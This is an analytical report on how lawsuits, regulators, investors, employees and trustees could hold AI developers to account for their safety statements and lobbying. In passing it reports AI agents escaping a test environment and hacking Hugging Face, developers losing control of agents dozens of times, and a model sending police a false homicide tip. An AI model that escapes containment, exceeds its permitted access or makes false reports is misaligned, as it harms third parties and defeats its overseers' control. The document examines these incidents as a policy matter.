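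## Lawsuits over misleading statements and harm that has not yet happened

Unlike a disclosure law, a court can make a company pay, change its practices or hand over internal documents, whether the company is listed, founder-controlled or private. American states and cities have sued oil companies, mostly over what the companies told the public about climate change. These suits rely on damage that has already happened.

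### Boulder's case against ExxonMobil and Suncor

Roughly two dozen municipalities and nine states are suing oil companies over climate-related harm, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026). The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in state court in 2018. They allege that the companies knew decades ago that fossil fuels would raise the risk of floods, extreme heat and wildfires, and hid the danger from consumers. They say the deception increased demand for fuel, the extra emissions added to global warming, and the warming cost Boulder money. They want the companies to help pay for past and future repairs, emergency services and property damage, according to NPR's *Supreme Court's new term kicks off with blockbuster climate change case* (2026).

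Boulder's evidence of deception is that Exxon's internal research tracked the warming while the company expressed doubts in public. Its evidence of damage includes the Marshall Fire of December 2021, which destroyed over 1,000 homes and caused more than $2 billion in property damage, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Colorado Supreme Court considers whether Boulder's climate lawsuit against Exxon and Suncor* (2025). Attribution science links the companies to such damage. Some researchers estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular fire or flood, and others estimate how much of the world's emissions came from each company's products. Boulder can therefore offer a court an estimate of what the companies owe, although they will contest it.

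The companies' main defence is that federal law governs pollution that crosses state lines, so Boulder cannot use Colorado law to make them pay for worldwide emissions. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for deception and is not trying to regulate emissions. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025, and the US Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. Justice Elena Kagan asked whether federal law should also have blocked the states' suits against tobacco and opioid companies. The companies' lawyer answered that tobacco had injured consumers "quite directly" (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*).

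Some justices doubted that the Court should decide the case before a trial. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, and a 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The Court will probably not rule until spring 2027, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026). After eight years, no jury has heard Boulder's evidence. Other courts have rejected similar suits, including three that Maryland's Supreme Court dismissed in 2026.

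### Why suits avoid the lobbying itself

Boulder is not asking a court to punish ExxonMobil for lobbying Congress, which courts treat as a form of petitioning the government protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court defined the scope of that protection in two antitrust cases, which gave the Noerr-Pennington doctrine its name. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had paid for a publicity campaign in favour of laws that would hurt trucking companies, and had made some of the material appear to come from independent groups. The Court ruled for the railroads even though their campaign was deceptive and they wanted to harm competitors. In *Pennington* (1965), it extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials. Lower courts have since applied the doctrine to many claims outside antitrust law.

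The protection does not cover "sham" petitioning, in which a company uses a government process only to harass someone, for example by filing baseless objections to delay a rival's licence. The trade groups that urged Governor Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act wanted the veto itself, so this exception would not apply to them. It is less certain whether the protection covers deliberate lies. In the federal government's case against the tobacco companies, an appeals court held in 2009 that it does not cover fraud, but courts are generally more tolerant of falsehoods in political campaigns than in court filings.

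Someone might sue Google because Shane Legg said that governments should regulate AI while trade groups linked to the company opposed New York's RAISE Act. The lobbying would be protected, and Legg's remark was an opinion about policy. Consumer protection law generally covers claims that could affect what people buy, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's views on legislation. A plaintiff would have a better chance suing over a statement about the product, such as a promise that the developer tests its models securely.

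Lobbying can still serve as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Court said that a judge may admit protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. A developer might assure customers that it could contain its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) while telling a senator's staff that it could not. A state could sue over the assurance and use the conversation with the staff to show that the company knew the assurance was false.

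### Claims that do not need a catastrophe

A city that copied Boulder's case and sued an AI developer over catastrophic risk would have no equivalent of the Marshall Fire. It would have no repair bill, and scientists would have no past disasters from which to estimate how much one company's model had contributed. Federal courts are also reluctant to award damages for a risk that has not yet caused harm. But several laws let someone sue earlier:

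| Legal claim | Who can bring it | Injury required | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for harm | Anyone harmed, including a city | Yes, with proof that the company caused it | Damages |
| Public nuisance | Mainly states and cities | A serious threat may be enough for an order | An order to stop, or to pay for repairs |
| False statement under California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
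| California consumer protection law | Attorney general and other prosecutors, or customers | Only customers must have lost money | Orders, penalties, refunds |
| Federal consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None for deception, likely injury for unfair conduct | Mostly orders, with fines for breaking them |
| Securities law | Investors or the SEC | Investors must have lost money | Damages or fines |

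The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to punishing a company for misleading people about a future catastrophe. Under the bill, a developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its most advanced models, or about how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement or was harmed by it.

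SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A developer could be liable for falsely denying that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A false claim that a chatbot was safe for teenagers would usually fall outside SB 53 and under ordinary consumer protection law.

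Lawmakers amended the bill to exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A case would matter to a company that large mainly if the court counted many violations or if damaging documents came out.

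SB 53 does not limit the rule to public statements, so its wording could cover a false claim about a model's dangers in a letter to a legislator. The developer would argue, however, that its right to petition protects the letter. Most lobbying would still fall outside the rule. For example, OpenAI's argument that SB 1047 could drive research abroad was a prediction about a bill, and a court could not easily call it a false statement about OpenAI's own models.

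*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers cannot avoid it completely, because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. But an executive can stop giving interviews about extinction, which would also improve the company's marks on any scorecard that measures it against its own statements.

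A federal law could also override SB 53, so companies that lobby for broad federal preemption are in effect lobbying against a law that punishes them for misleading people about catastrophic risk. ExxonMobil has argued in court for eight years that existing federal law blocks Boulder's suit, and the new law that AI developers are asking Congress to write would make such a defence much easier.

### California's case against OpenAI

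On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging it "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

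Like Boulder's, the claim compares a reassuring public statement with what the company allegedly knew. California can more easily show who caused the harm, without a statistical model, because OpenAI has said that its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the damage on record is far smaller than a wildfire's, and much of Bonta's case concerns possible future harm. He warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, and argues that the risk itself is a public nuisance. If the court agrees, states will have a way to act on AI risk before a catastrophe. If it does not, Bonta can still pursue the deception claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

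The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that law without proving that anyone was hurt. Penalties can grow large because courts may count violations by how many people a deceptive message reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

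OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers' failures would not excuse a false promise. The reports help OpenAI argue that it was open about the problem, at least after July. But Bonta has used OpenAI's own disclosures, which may lead other companies to publish less. He replies that OpenAI has not told his office enough, and a court can order the company to produce documents that it would not publish voluntarily.

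Other states have focused on harm to people already using ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they falsely assured users that the product was safe while it encouraged self-harm and violence. Eight more states sued in October over alleged harm to children and dangerous advice. These cases avoid the problem of future harm because the injuries have allegedly already happened, but they have little to do with the catastrophes that AI leaders warn about.

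The Supreme Court's ruling on Boulder will probably affect California's suit less than the climate cases. The oil companies argue that Colorado cannot apply its own law because it is the state where the pollution does damage, not where it starts. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California is suing over the conduct of a company within its borders. Florida is suing a company based elsewhere, but over a product that people in Florida use directly.

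None of these suits challenges OpenAI's lobbying, but a settlement could cover it. When the large tobacco companies settled with 46 states in 1998, they agreed to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and to stop opposing certain state and local laws meant to keep tobacco from young people. A court would have had trouble imposing the second term over a First Amendment objection, but a company can agree to give up some of its freedom to lobby. As part of a settlement, California could ask OpenAI to publish its position on every AI safety bill. OpenAI would have little reason to accept unless it feared losing at trial.

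### The FTC inquiry

The FTC, the federal agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and requested marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It can use the marketing materials to compare what the companies promised customers with what happened during testing.

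The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company published its prospectus, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026).

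The FTC can act against an unfair practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, so the absence of harm to date is less of an obstacle here. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, has said that logs showed the AI systems were following instructions and not acting on their own, while OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as dangerous action "that no human directed". If Ferguson is right, a developer would find it harder to blame an unpredictable machine, but the FTC might also treat the incidents as ordinary security failures and ignore the warnings about losing control of AI.

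The inquiry is a doubtful remedy for the say-do gap because the reported demands do not cover lobbying, and the FTC would face the same constitutional protection if it tried to punish lobbying. Ferguson also helps lead an AI task force for a president who has resisted calls to slow AI development. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it would probably remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny. If Anthropic is right, an agency under political pressure could be hardest on the company whose lobbying most closely matches its own warnings. However, OpenAI received an equally long demand, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

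### What investors can sue over after a listing

Anthropic's listing gave its new shareholders a right to sue that the founders cannot take away with their 50.1% of the vote. Investors who bought in the offering can sue over an important falsehood or misleading half-truth in the registration statement without having to show that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, including annual reports and executives' speeches, they must generally prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. They must also have suffered a loss, but a fall in the share price is enough. At a company worth $2 trillion, a 1% fall removes $20 billion. Only some shareholders could recover their part of such a loss, but the total could still be far larger than an SB 53 penalty.

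Anthropic's warnings are unusually broad. Its prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, and the company said the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported that Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that the company's safeguards might fail. An investor who lost money after such a failure would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the risk.

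A warning protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a filing that said misuse of its data might harm the business, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused users' data. Anthropic wrote that its models "may" take harmful actions, although some already had. But it had publicly disclosed several incidents before the listing, including one in which a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Investors could sue more easily over a serious incident that Anthropic had not disclosed.

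Private lobbying could expose that kind of omission. Suppose a developer said in a filing to investors that it was ready for mandatory safety tests and expected them to give it an advantage over less careful rivals, while privately asking senators to remove the tests because its next model would fail them. The filing would be misleading about the company's business, and investors could sue over it, using the request to the senators as evidence. A filing that said only that the company supported sensible regulation would probably be too vague to sue over.

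A company's political positions can also matter to investors. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security" after it resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A company could mislead shareholders about its revenue if it told them it had good relations with the government while its lobbying was about to cost it a large contract. Anthropic has made a lawsuit over such a statement harder to bring by warning of government scrutiny in advance.

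A company is mostly safe from these lawsuits if it says nothing. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot use the main federal antifraud rule to sue over a pure omission, only over one that makes the company's other statements misleading. Google could therefore say nothing to shareholders about the RAISE Act while its trade groups fought it. Investors must also show a loss. If a developer publicly supports strict rules and secretly helps to defeat them, its profits may rise, and its shareholders lose nothing unless the discovery drives away customers or provokes the government. The people who would have benefited from the rules might be harmed, but they cannot sue under securities law unless they also bought the shares.

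New York's attorney general brought a climate version of the investor claim against ExxonMobil. The state accused the company of telling investors that it planned for one set of future carbon costs while using lower figures internally. The state did not have to prove that ExxonMobil meant to deceive anyone, but it lost at trial in 2019 because the judge found that the statements would not have misled a reasonable investor. A mismatch between an AI developer's warning about catastrophe and its position on a safety bill would be harder for investors to value than ExxonMobil's carbon cost figures.

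Executives' promises may give investors something more specific to sue over. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. Courts often dismiss general promises as corporate optimism, and a later change of mind would not make his statement false at the time. An investor would need evidence that, when he spoke, Anthropic had already decided to release a model it did not consider safe. OpenAI's private investors can sue for fraud too, but without a public filing they would have to rely on what the company told them during the sale.

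## Employees, trustees and attorneys general as sources of pressure

Investors can sue an AI developer over a misleading statement only after they lose money, and they cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or use a ballot to put a question to OpenAI's board. Pressure on these companies to explain their lobbying may therefore have to come from people other than shareholders. Employees can threaten to leave, Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's non-profit parent choose directors, and state attorneys general can delay a transaction or go to court. Each has some power that BNP Paribas lacked at Chevron, but they have rarely used it over lobbying.

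### What Amazon's staff asked for and got

Amazon pays many employees partly in shares, and a group that became Amazon Employees for Climate Justice began by using theirs to file a shareholder resolution asking for a company-wide climate plan. The resolution won about 31% of the vote in May 2019, and more than 8,000 employees signed an open letter supporting it. The signatories complained that in 2018 Amazon had given money to 68 members of Congress who had voted against every climate bill, and they asked the company to withhold support from politicians who delayed action.

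That September the group planned a walkout with more specific demands. It wanted Amazon to reach zero emissions by 2030, stop selling custom cloud services that help companies extract oil and gas, and stop funding politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change. The day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, promised net-zero emissions by 2040 and announced an order for 100,000 electric vans. He said Amazon would keep serving oil companies and would look closely at its political donations.

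The staff therefore got a climate target with a deadline ten years later than they wanted, and very little on lobbying. Amazon also fired two of the organisers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, in April 2020, saying they had repeatedly broken company policies. It settled their complaint in 2021, shortly before a federal labour hearing.

### What AI staff have asked for

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed at which companies build more capable models, when it appeared in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies should carefully "pace" this work, NPR reported. But the blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises and would not slow down unless the whole industry did. It is hard to say how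 much the letter contributed to Amodei's support for pacing, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, which gave every developer another reason to talk about caution.

The Amazon campaigners confronted one employer, and Bezos had to answer them. When employees of several companies sign a joint letter, each chief executive can agree with it and wait for the others to act. A joint letter does avoid the objection that a company acting alone would fall behind. But that objection hardly applies to lobbying, because a developer could publish its position on every safety bill without losing ground to its competitors in building models.

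Staff have also tried to influence AI legislation directly. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California safety bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it, and Newsom vetoed it. In 2026, after its employees objected, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill limiting developers' liability for disasters. This request was much easier to grant, because the bill was embarrassing to defend and OpenAI was giving up a legal protection it did not yet have, whereas SB 1047 would have put new duties on the company.

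### Scarce staff with valuable shares

The letter's signatories made up little more than 1% of Amazon's roughly 650,000 employees in 2019, and most worked in jobs that Amazon could fill. The same proportion of Anthropic's 5,300 staff would be about 70 people. If those 70 were experienced researchers, losing them could set back a new model, and competitors would hire them within days. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, according to thezvi, which is a rough indication of how much depends on each of them.

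However, staff can object only to lobbying they know about. Researchers do not sit in on meetings with congressional offices, and the public learned of Anthropic's draft federal bill through a leak. California law forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which should protect an engineer who publicly supports a bill the company opposes. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but a company's private request to weaken a bill would seldom count as one.

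Owning shares may make staff less willing to object. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for the other employees is less than $18 million. At the higher average, a safety law that took 5% off the share price would cost an employee $2.2 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth stayed tied to the price.

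But an engineer with $5 million in the bank can also afford to resign, unlike one who depends on next month's salary. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, and Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, both told NPR that the money could change how Anthropic's staff behave. They may be right about the average employee, but a campaign needs only a few dozen people whose departure would hurt the company.

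Events at OpenAI in 2023 are the best evidence of what staff can do when nearly all of them agree. After the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave together. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a five-day campaign by staff, Microsoft and venture capitalists that ended with Altman back in charge and two of the three directors who had dismissed him gone. The staff held valuable equity, though many were also angry that the board had barely explained the dismissal. Whatever their motives, they used their leverage to defeat the board that was supposed to put the mission first.

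### What Anthropic's trustees can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not depend on employees or investors for its ordinary powers, and its trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the five seats are filled, according to Lichtenberg. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The early trustees included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but none of the current four has made a career in that field. thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

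The trustees' main power is to elect and remove the Class T directors, who are meant to hold four of the seven board seats. The trust chooses three of these directors freely, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust cannot appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

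Suppose the trustees wanted the board to order an outside review of Anthropic's lobbying, and the founders did not. The three directors whom the trust chooses freely might vote for the review, and the three elected by the founders' votes might vote against it. The seventh director, whom both sides had to accept, would decide, but if that seat were empty, the vote would be tied. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would decide whether to order a review of lobbying that he oversees.

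The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trust named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. They lost that majority in May, when another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, leaving the trust with three of the six remaining directors. The business ethics scholar Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic promised.

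The trustees have no direct authority over lobbying. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies them any power over daily management or strategy, and a company's position on a bill is a matter of strategy. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. The directors it elects could vote to do so, but they owe their duties to the company and need not do what the trustees want.

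The trustees are left with advice and the threat to replace a director. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Requiring similar notice before the company takes a position on a major AI safety bill would add little burden. The trustees could not stop the lobbying, but they could object before the company committed itself, and they have no stake in the profits that a weaker law might protect.

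### How the trust can end

Accounts of who can override the trust differ. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust, described a rule letting a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees, with the required share rising as the company's technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune still reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In October, loops found no such rule in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

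After the listing, NPR reported a different test, under which all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree to dissolve the trust. Anthropic probably changed the rule when it prepared to go public, which would explain why older and newer accounts differ. The summary on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists the trust's powers but not how anyone can end them.

The votes of Class E, the special shares for staff, probably count in the shareholder vote on overruling the trust. An ordinary vote would add nothing to the founders' agreement, since the founders already hold 50.1%, but thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust together with the employees, and Tallarita warned NPR about the same alliance. According to thezvi, staff hold Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. An employee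 who has pledged most of her stock has less to gain personally from a higher share price, though she may still want the charity to receive more.

The newer rule better protects the trust from investors who want Anthropic to lobby for lighter regulation, because they can no longer end it themselves and one founder's refusal would save it. The trust is also better protected than a lobbying resolution, since four founders can decide an ordinary shareholder vote. But the people who can end the trust now include the executives whose lobbying the trustees might question.

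### The OpenAI Foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's non-profit parent has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove every director. The foundation could replace the whole board if the directors refused to review the company's lobbying.

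The OpenAI Foundation could press the company only if its directors chose to. At the restructuring, Altman and every other Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board, so a demand from the Foundation would have come from nearly the same people who received it. American tax law bars the Foundation, as a charity, from supporting candidates and limits how much it may lobby, but these restrictions do not generally apply to a separate company it controls.

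The restructuring needed the approval, or at least the silence, of two attorneys general. OpenAI began as a Delaware charity based in California, and both states supervise charities to make sure that their assets serve the stated purpose. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could have sued to stop the plan. They negotiated changes and then said that they would not object. The main terms that OpenAI accepted were these:

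| Term | What it requires | Whether it could reach lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Mission first on safety | On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' returns | Possibly, if a position on a safety bill is a safety question |
| Safety and Security Committee | A Foundation committee, chaired by Kolter, can order safeguards or stop a model's release | No, it covers how OpenAI builds and releases models |
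| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board | Indirectly, since they could ask questions the company's board would not |
| Notice | The company must tell the attorneys general before major changes to its governance | No |

None of these terms mentions lobbying. The first comes closest, because a decision to oppose mandatory outside testing looks like a decision about safety. If it is one, OpenAI's directors may not oppose the tests merely because testing would delay sales. They could still oppose them on the ground that a bad law would drive research to less careful developers, which is an argument about the mission. Only the attorneys general could realistically enforce this limit, and they would have to show the directors' motives.

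The attorneys general may get another chance to bargain with OpenAI. One expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price. In return, they could ask OpenAI to publish its positions on AI safety bills, as California could in settling its lawsuit. They would not have this chance with Anthropic, because no charity owns or controls it.

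### The duty to balance interests

Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, so each company's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. xAI was also a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024.

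Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so members of the public cannot, even if the company's conduct affects them directly. At a listed company, shareholders need $2 million of stock, which was about 17,900 shares at Anthropic's opening price. They can combine their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 each would be enough. The threshold depends on shares rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could probably sue even though they cannot vote on a lobbying resolution. For private companies the threshold is 2%, which would be $28 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring and easily qualifies, but it has its own interest in lighter rules.

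Winning a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. A balancing decision satisfies the law if the directors are informed, have no personal stake in it, and do not reach a result that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose Anthropic opposed an audit law that would cost it $500 million a year, and a pension fund sued. The directors could reply that the audit law would help less careful competitors, as some reasonable people believe. A judge who favored the audit law would still have to rule for the directors.

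The best claim would be that the directors never considered the matter. If the company's lobbyists fought a safety bill for six months and the board's minutes did not mention it, the directors could hardly say they had made an informed decision. A careful board can prevent such a claim by discussing the company's lobbying once or twice a year and recording its reasons. Outsiders would not usually see the minutes, but the directors would at least have had to decide whether the lobbying served the mission.

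A shareholder who thinks Anthropic has spent too much to promote regulation could also sue the board for neglecting profit, and courts would show the directors the same deference. HeadTopics calls the law for public benefit companies worth trillions of dollars largely uncharted, but the wording of the statute gives courts little reason to second-guess directors in either case.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and measures for this report and is free to include lobbying. Investors could ask for that without a new law or a vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the trust to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance these interests properly, which implies that it did not consider the legal duty enough.

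### How far these checks depend on the leaders

Sceptics argue that all these arrangements work only while the company's leaders let them. OpenAI's non-profit board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it still lost the fight over his dismissal within a week. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Anthropic's trust can hold the company to account on AI safety only up to a point, according to HeadTopics. He told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay the release of its Mythos model for several months, when the company believed it was ahead of its competitors. The delay suggests good judgement by both, but it does not show what the trustees could do if the founders disagreed.

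The timing of the founders' special share also supports the sceptics. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic added it after the first draft of the prospectus. One of the trust's four board seats was empty at the time. The trust is also not known to have ever overruled management.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. This is partly because Anthropic's trust is weaker, since it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. But staff and investors also have less reason to unite against a body that cannot cause a sudden crisis. Three directors who asked every quarter for an account of the company's lobbying might last longer than a board that began by dismissing the chief executive.

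The sceptics are also least convincing about trustees who choose their own successors and have no shares to lose. Bernanke does not need Anthropic's approval, and newspapers would report his resignation in protest the same day. A trustee who threatened to resign over lobbying would embarrass the company more than a shareholder resolution that failed with 31% of the vote. The threat works only if outsiders learn the reason, which depends on whether trustees are free to speak after they leave.

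Voters elect the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so they do not depend on the company's leaders. But a state that wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to punish it. When Bonta announced the 2025 agreement, he counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the things he had won, though he sued the company about a year later.
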